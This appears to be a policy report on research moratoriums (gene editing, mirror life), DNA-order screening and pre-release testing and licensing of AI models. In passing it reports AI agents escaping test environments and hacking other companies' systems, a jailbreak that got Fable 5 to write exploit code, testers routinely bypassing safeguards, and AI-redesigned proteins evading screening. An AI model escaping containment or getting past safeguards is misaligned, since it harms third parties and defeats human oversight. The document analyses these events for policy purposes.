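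The alliance represents more than 400 members, many of them companies that treat patients by editing ordinary body cells. It warned that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. These companies therefore have a commercial reason to support the moratorium. Start-ups that want to edit embryos have the opposite interest, and by late 2025 some were looking for countries whose laws would allow it. That November the three organisations repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), rejecting the claim that the technology was ready. (ISCT is the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy.)

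Unlike the 1974 pause, this moratorium covers only clinical use, so researchers can still study embryos in the laboratory where the law allows. According to a news report ISCT listed in June 2026, base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. Researchers can gather this kind of evidence without starting a pregnancy, and it could eventually settle whether to end the moratorium.

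### Mirror organisms

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that doing so is at least a decade away. Their group of 38 included people who had hoped to create one.

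Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or respond properly. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, which would help them spread in the environment, and some mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala and colleagues stress that their analysis is uncertain, but could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species.

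They also considered and rejected Brenner's solution from 1975, which here would mean making a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory. The bacterium might evolve out of that dependence, and anyone who had a safe version could remove the safeguard fairly easily. The benefits of making mirror bacteria look small compared with the risks. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

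The group recommended that no one be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support such work. It also wanted to stop two earlier steps, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins, but it would leave research on individual mirror molecules alone. The restriction has no end date and is meant to last unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of that evidence could come from testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which doesn't require a mirror organism.

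Two members of the group wrote in a 2025 commentary for Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it was safe. The harder debate was about which earlier steps toward mirror life to restrict. A mirror protein is harmless by itself, but at some point a collection of mirror parts becomes most of a bacterium. The two members could not yet say what the rules should be or who would enforce them.

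The United States has since made one rule, a footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) that extends the July funding ban to mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson welcomed it but complained that scientists had seriously discussed the distant risks of mirror life while saying little about gain-of-function work that was already 20 years old. The footnote mentions only the creation of organisms, so it might not cover a laboratory that wanted a complete mirror genome for some other purpose, a step that Adamala and colleagues also wanted to prevent.

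Since no one can make a mirror bacterium yet, scientists have so far given up only research that might lead to one. That is a real sacrifice for the few who had spent years on it, but governments lose almost nothing.

### What went with a pause that held

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable gene editing | Mirror organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A small field of specialists, many with public grants | Any skilled team with access to embryos | Nobody yet; a few scientists had it as a goal |
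| Commercial interest | Little in 1974 | Start-ups in favour, most of the gene-therapy industry against | Very little |
| End point | Better evidence or containment, with a meeting due in early 1975 | None at first; ten years proposed in 2025 | None, unless evidence shows it is safe |
| Sanctions | None during the pause; loss of NIH money afterwards | National bans; prison in China | Loss of US federal funding since July 2026 |
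| Result | No known breach in seven months | Edited children announced in 2018 | All known work stopped by 2025 |

Formal sanctions don't explain which pauses held. The 1974 moratorium held without any, and He Jiankui went ahead with heritable editing although it was already illegal in many countries. Sanctions may still have discouraged others since then, but nobody can count the people who decided not to try.

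The number of actors and the money at stake better explain the difference between the 1974 moratorium and the one on gene editing. In 1974 the people who could do the experiments mostly knew each other, and only a handful of those at Asilomar worked for companies. The Asilomar meeting was also already planned, so a scientist who disliked the moratorium could wait a few months and argue against it in person, as Watson did. Opponents of the gene-editing moratorium have had no comparable meeting to decide whether to lift it.

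These are only three cases, and the helpful features tend to occur together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. The mirror-life pause has few actors and little money against it, which is encouraging, but it hasn't been tested. It will be if building a mirror bacterium becomes practical and somebody finds a profitable use for one.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

People often cite Asilomar as proof that a field can slow itself down. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* did so in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. But the article immediately added that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may, and that companies are rushing to profit from AI.

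In both recombinant DNA research and AI, the people doing the work raised the alarm, and only a few groups could do the most advanced work. Berg thought the scientists' initiative was the main reason the public trusted them. But the public could see that Berg's colleagues were giving something up, whereas when the head of an AI company asks everyone to slow down, people reasonably wonder whether the company would benefit.

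Berg himself doubted that Asilomar would work for later disputes. In 2004 he wrote that stem cells, gene therapy and modified crops involved too much economic self-interest and too many conflicts over values. He added that in 1975 the scientists had settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. His objection about economic self-interest clearly applies to AI, where companies are competing for a market worth far more than molecular biology was in 1974. His point about opposition probably applies too, since the White House had rejected a slowdown before anyone could hold a conference about it.

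The technical differences may be just as important. Participants at Asilomar could sort experiments by organism and assign each class a level of containment. A general-purpose AI model is harder to sort this way. Weakened bacteria also let the biologists resume work before they understood the risk. AI companies have no reliable equivalent, and in 2026 some of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and broke into another company's systems.

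The Asilomar pause was also much narrower than people tend to remember. Berg's group asked for a halt to two kinds of experiment, most other research continued, and interim rules existed the day after the conference closed. A pause on one kind of AI training, with a date for deciding what comes next, would be closer to that precedent than a general slowdown. It would still need a source of leverage over AI companies to replace NIH's grants.

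## Screening DNA orders and paying for defences

Bans and moratoriums reduce danger by stopping experiments. A government can also let the research continue while keeping its most dangerous ingredients from people who would misuse them, and it can pay for protection in case that fails. Scientists give up very little under either measure, so both appeal to governments that worry about falling behind.

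### How a supplier checks an order

Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA from a company, which makes whatever sequence they send it. In 2002, microbiologists spent $300,000 building a poliovirus from scratch. The same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the essay. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other points where someone could interrupt an attempt to make a biological weapon, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. A supplier can tell from a DNA order what the customer is making, but can tell little about a buyer's plans from an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies worldwide make DNA as long as a gene.

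Software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of pathogens and toxins. Guidance from Rutgers University defines a "sequence of concern" partly as one that resembles a regulated pathogen or toxin more than anything else. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a looser test would flag a lot of ordinary research.

The supplier also checks the customer's publications and employer, and searches sanctions lists for the customer's name. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends verifying everyone who receives a sequence of concern and keeping records of each transfer.

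If a university laboratory orders part of a toxin gene and the screening software flags it, the company's staff check the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A toxin specialist with a credible project will probably get it after a short delay. If the checks discredit the customer's account, the company should refuse the order and may report it to the authorities.

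Sequence checks are cheap, and some of the software is free. Customer checks cost more because people do them. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and AI-assisted review cost $1.18, with the AI-assisted checks at least as accurate. For a new customer who orders a $70 gene, the human check would cost a fifth of the gene's price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

### Why suppliers want to be regulated

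The industry began by regulating itself. In 2009 several companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity now screen voluntarily.

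That figure is only partly reassuring, because a few large companies have much of the capacity and a buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier. IFP reports that several studies in which testers posed as customers found the industry's screening inadequate. Only one of these studies, from 2025, is public, and other experts disputed its methods. The rest are unpublished for security reasons, so outsiders can't judge how bad the problem is.

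A company that screens DNA orders pays for the checks, delays some orders and occasionally turns away a paying customer, while everyone shares the benefit, including its competitors. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the risk looks remote to any one company, and without good records it would be hard to trace misused DNA to its maker. Jason Gammack, who runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA manufacturer that screens, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier may win orders by skipping the checks. The disadvantage to companies that screen grows as DNA gets cheaper and profit margins shrink.

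Large DNA suppliers want a law that requires screening. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed the main Senate bill, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). They would gain from it because they already pay for screening and some of their smaller rivals don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the challenges for American policy. That risk seems a good reason to watch who writes the standards, but not to leave screening voluntary.

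The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The requirement would place little burden on their own companies, since the DNA companies would do the screening.

To estimate how many DNA suppliers need to screen orders, IFP and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled a would-be attacker who may give up, get caught or try another supplier. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% barely helped, but protection rose quickly once the share passed 50–60%. Their target is 80%. They compare screening to LoJack, a hidden tracker for stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but theft fell sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. For the same reason, IFP is wary of publishing lists of suppliers that screen.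 The model comes from people who campaign for screening, and nobody has good data on how would-be attackers behave. Still, its main result is plausible, and it is a reason not to wait for voluntary screening to spread.

### American rules for grant holders

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework that had let suppliers vouch for themselves. The replacement came 15 months after the deadline set by Executive Order 14292. Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks, sets out the conditions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must use screening tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),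 check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, the same penalty as under the July ban on dangerous research.

About 75% of American life-science research had federal funding in late 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). But someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy affects them only indirectly. It gives suppliers who want grant holders' business a reason to build a screening system, which they may then use for all customers. There is some evidence for this. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

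A supplier that serves only private customers has no such reason. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in *Science*'s report on the policy, which 王 (2026) summarised in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a later president could revise it.

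### The Senate bill

A bill by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would also cover the private market. Cotton introduced it as S. 3741 on January 29, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to customers in the United States, and to makers and resellers of synthesis machines. A supplier in Shenzhen with American customers would have to comply, even if those customers had no grants.

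The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. It would keep a list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones. It would also have a confidential way to spot suspicious patterns across suppliers. Universities with a good record could get quicker review, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks.

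The bill also provides for conformity assessment, in which someone other than the supplier checks whether the supplier follows the rules. Auditors would examine how the supplier had handled its orders and customers, and testers would try at random intervals to get past its screening. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status.

The Attorney General could sue violators. A court could order them to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company, with both limits rising with inflation. A large manufacturer could afford those damages, but losing its approved status would probably hurt more, because nobody with federal funds could buy from it.

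The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. NTI, which has endorsed it, now hopes for a combined House and Senate version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). The House did pass H.R. 3029 in July, as BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) records. That bill supports voluntary standards and would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

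California acted first. Its law forbids companies to make or sell synthetic DNA in the state unless they follow the federal framework and say so publicly, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The law names the 2024 version of the framework, which the federal government replaced five weeks after the law was enacted. This mismatch roughly fits Gammack's warning in July that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to run.

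### Europe, Britain and China

| | Who must screen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Issued in November; full effect in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Anyone selling synthetic DNA or the machines to US customers | Not passed |
| California | Anyone making or selling either in the state | Enacted in September |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers of certain high-risk products and benchtop machines | Proposal |
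| United Kingdom | Nobody by law | Government priority |
| China | Nobody under a national mandate | Some large companies screen voluntarily |

The EU proposal is unusual because it adds a security requirement to a package that mostly removes rules. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would avoid £3.50 in losses for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. IFP cites these figures approvingly. The estimate must depend on a guess about how often screening would prevent a pandemic, and there is no past case to check that guess against.

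China is the most important country for screening outside the United States, because about a third of suppliers of gene-length DNA are there. Two of the biggest Chinese companies, BGI and GenScript, belong to the international consortium. ChinaTalk argues that parts of China's Biosecurity Law could be read as calling for screening, and that customer checks would be fairly easy for a government that already verifies most people's identities.

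According to ChinaTalk, American biotechnology wouldn't suffer if the United States made screening mandatory and China didn't, because ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, goes further and expects a mandate to help American suppliers. By Franz's figures, the United States has 55% of the world market, so Chinese companies would have to screen or lose their American customers. This is convincing for sales within the United States, but a mandate wouldn't help an American supplier competing for a customer in, say, Brazil against a company that sells nothing to Americans and can skip the checks. Still, the extra cost is small, and mandatory screening is among the cautious policies that harm competitiveness least.

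Screening may not stay effective, however. Franz describes a study led by Microsoft in which AI tools redesigned worrying proteins so that screening software missed them. After the developers updated the software, it still missed about 3%. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that technical advances over the previous six months mean that gene-length screening alone isn't enough. They work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that has championed screening. They remain optimistic about improving screening, but say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

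### Protection before danger

IFP sees screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, antibody drugs and protective equipment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He doubted that people could permanently stop a technology while science continued, but thought they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

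If a dangerous technique becomes widely available in ten years and a defence against it in twelve, people will be exposed for two years. Developing the defence two years sooner or delaying the technique by two years would close that gap. Slowing all of science by two years would delay both and leave the gap unchanged. A general slowdown therefore helps only if people use the time to work on protection.

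Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a principle for governments and other funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies make the risky technology less dangerous, as when a developer trains an AI model to refuse harmful requests. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the harm a risky technology can do without changing the technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. The approach to substitutes is modelled on climate policy, where governments have promoted low-emission energy over fossil fuels. Applying the principle requires foreseeing what a technology will do and having some control over its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

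Developing defences faster appeals to a government that fears its rivals because it can do so without giving up its lead, though it has to spend money. The policy therefore doesn't depend on other states showing restraint.

### What governments pay for

Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy came with about £1.5 billion a year in spending, on work ranging from animal health to outbreak detection. America's network for detecting viruses in wastewater cost about $125 million a year in 2025, when the White House proposed cutting its budget to $25 million.

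The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which depends largely on government money, drew up a $3.5 billion plan for 2022–2026. The plan's goal is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, compared with nearly a year for COVID-19. Faster development alone would not ensure adequate supply. IFP points out that poor countries waited more than two years for enough COVID-19 vaccine, even though that rollout was the fastest in history.

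Cleaner indoor air avoids some of that delay, because filters and ultraviolet lamps work on airborne germs that nobody has identified yet. ARPA-H, the American health research agency that backs high-risk projects, launched a programme in 2024 to develop buildings that detect and remove airborne germs. But many buildings would need the equipment before an outbreak, when installing it seems least urgent.

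In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Companies spend far more than this on making models more capable.

### When defences add to the danger

Defensive research can be dual-use. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development started DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to prevent pandemics by finding unknown animal viruses and working out which might infect people. Critics, including Esvelt, feared that it would also reveal to the world which viruses could cause a pandemic, and the agency ended it in the second half of 2023. Similarly, AI researchers worked on training models with human feedback partly to make them safer, but the method also made chatbots much more useful, and companies went on to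 sell them.

Some defences carry more of this risk than others. Nobody can learn how to make a virus from an air filter, and a sewage test reveals very little. Research on how a pathogen might escape a vaccine is among the riskiest work, and the July ban may cover it. A government could reasonably start with defences that work against many threats and reveal little about any of them. These also have fewer military uses, so a rival has less reason to mistake them for a weapons programme.

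Bostrom and Sandbrink both wanted to slow dangerous technology as well as fund defences, so a minister who cites them only on spending leaves out part of their argument. A government might be tempted to fund defences instead of restricting anything, because limits provoke opposition while vaccines create jobs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins wants more money for vaccines and hospitals because screening can't cover every route to a dangerous pathogen, but she still considers screening necessary.

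The American record suggests that a government that restricts dangerous research won't necessarily spend more on defences. In August 2025, while NIH was freezing dangerous gain-of-function projects, the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Officials questioned how well these vaccines worked against respiratory viruses and promised to fund other kinds. But mRNA vaccines were among the first available against COVID-19, and they are unusually quick to redesign for a new virus.

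## Testing and licensing AI models before release

A DNA supplier can refuse an order because it sees the sequence before it ships anything. AI development has a similar point, after a developer has trained a model and before the public can use it. A release gate tests the model at that point and gives someone the power to act on the result. In the summer of 2026, the United States set up something close to a release gate without passing a law or publishing the rules.

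### What a gate needs

No government has the staff to test every model, so a licensing system needs a threshold for choosing which ones to test. Computing power is the easiest measure to use, because a developer knows roughly how much it will need before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below a fixed threshold.

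A capability trigger, such as skill at breaking into computers, is closer to what people fear, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it has that capability. The trigger can also be the developer's revenue. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups avoid those duties even if their models are dangerous.

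SB 53, however, relies on disclosure instead of technical mandates, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. Large developers must publish their safety procedures, but nobody has to approve them, so the law isn't a gate. A gate requires someone to test a model, decide whether it passed, and have the power to delay a failed model's release, limit it to certain customers, forbid it or withdraw the model later. China has had a gate of sorts since 2023, when it began to require security assessments of public chatbots.

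### An order that ruled out licensing

The American effort to test AI models before release began after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, found thousands of unknown security flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that an early draft of the government's response would have made vetting mandatory. Another draft called for 90 days of access to each new model.

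President Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) use a classified benchmark to set a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether its new model crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and then work with them to choose "trusted partners" who get the model next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait much longer. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

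All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the president couldn't have created one by order without authority from an existing law or a new one. Still, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is exactly what a mandatory system would need. A later Congress could make the existing test compulsory.

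### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the government used other means to force two Anthropic models off the market. Anthropic had released both on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model, had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

On June 12, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two AI models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

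The withdrawal followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though other people with access to those models could check it.

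Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

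The order's legal basis was shaky. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that this rule is a strained fit for a chatbot, whose answers don't exist until someone asks a question. The Biden administration had planned a control category for model weights, but Trump's own officials rescinded the rule in May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that outside lawyers were partly guessing because the government hadn't disclosed its order.

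Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The administration's motives were hard to read because of its bad relations with Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was suing over it. But officials had received a report that safeguards on a very capable model had failed, and they had no established procedure for judging how serious the failure was. An agency in that position might reasonably order a stop before investigating.

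The episode also exposed a problem with the pass mark. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, so a rule that no jailbreak may exist would fail every model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
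- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A common scale would make the next decision less arbitrary, but officials will use it to judge models made by some of the companies drafting it.

### GPT-5.6 and the private rulebook

The next company, OpenAI, limited a release at the government's request, without an order. On June 26, it announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

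Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the two cases as parts of one system. OpenAI had just watched the government shut off a competitor's best models, so it could guess what might happen if it refused. The center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that officials now decide when companies may release a model and who gets it first, without a law authorizing them to do so. Conner grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But a president with this much discretion could hold back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions if the government discloses them and courts can review them.

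By early August the government had a framework for evaluating AI models, but it disclosed little about it beyond saying that it would stay private. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, still couldn't establish which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

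Some secrecy is sensible, because a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might give attackers ideas. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, points out that officials have for decades published the level at which export rules on encryption and computer hardware apply, while keeping their assessment methods classified. The same arrangement for AI would at least let a developer work out whether it was about to be reviewed.

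### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord is broader than the June order because its controls must cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. It also applies earlier because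 it covers models still in training.

On December 3, the White House announced that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date.

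No outsider can stop a release under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, and noted that Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI. The accord allows that its steps might become law. Until then, its value depends heavily on whether the auditors publish what they find, or at least tell the government.

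### What Brussels can do

The EU has wider formal powers. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has only been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

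A developer must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold, but doesn't need a licence to sell it. The Commission can recall the model after release.

The duties that the EU postponed concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but will now apply from December 2027 for most of these uses and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. It also presented the change as part of a drive to cut costs and make European companies more competitive. The delay didn't change the rules for frontier models. That makes some sense, because those rules fall on a few companies, mostly American, while the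 high-risk rules fall on thousands of European ones.

Investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI may become the first big test of the Commission's powers. Both companies disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

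### Britain's testers

Britain has no law requiring licences for AI models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They could routinely get around the safeguards in the version they tested. Anthropic then released the model, as it was free to do.

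The arrangement gives developers expert testing they might otherwise have to pay for, and it lets testers change their methods without waiting for Parliament. But Britain can't delay a model whose test results look bad. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and has yet to pass them.

### Amodei's proposal, and who would gain from it

For years, Anthropic's Dario Amodei supported only transparency rules because he thought nobody knew enough to write anything stricter. Anthropic had found that minor requirements in its own voluntary policies could take up nearly all the effort, while the policies left out some of the biggest dangers. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough, and he wanted a stricter law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which an agency has to certify before they carry passengers.

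His proposal would require a qualified third party to test any model above a threshold of computing power. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. They could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

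Anthropic's plan invites the suspicion that the company is asking for rules it can afford and its smaller competitors can't. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Architecture of AI Gatekeeping* (The Monexus, 2026) relays the charge of regulatory capture. The article is hostile and compares the plan to the American drug regulator, whereas Amodei's main model is the aviation regulator. But the rules could favor large companies whatever anyone's motives, because an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and the largest developers already employ people who could write the standards.

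A computing threshold partly answers this objection, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and would never reach the threshold. The objection applies more strongly to the existing American system. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the framework, which the government had gone over with the biggest ones. Small developers can ask officials whether their models qualify, but they can't plan around the threshold because they aren't allowed to see it.

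Others object to any mandatory check before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that the power to stop a model will become a political tool for whoever holds office next. It prefers the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have done with the Commerce Department since 2024. Conner's examples suggest that the danger is real. But the government stopped two models in June without any licensing law, so not having one offers limited protection. A statute would at least specify who decides, on what grounds and how to appeal. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew the same lesson from its own case and said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

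American courts usually expect a licence for speech to come with clear standards, a quick decision and a right of appeal. The constitution might require some of these safeguards in licences for AI models too. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but he would still build free-speech protections into any licence for them.

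| | Trigger | Tester | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework | Classified cyber threshold | Federal agencies | Nobody, formally |
| US export controls, June 12 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | No formal test | Commerce Department |
| White House accord | Signing it | The company and its auditor | The company |
| EU AI Act | Computing power, or a Commission decision | The developer; the Commission can check | The Commission, once a model is on the market |
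| United Kingdom | The developer's agreement | AI Security Institute | Only the developer |
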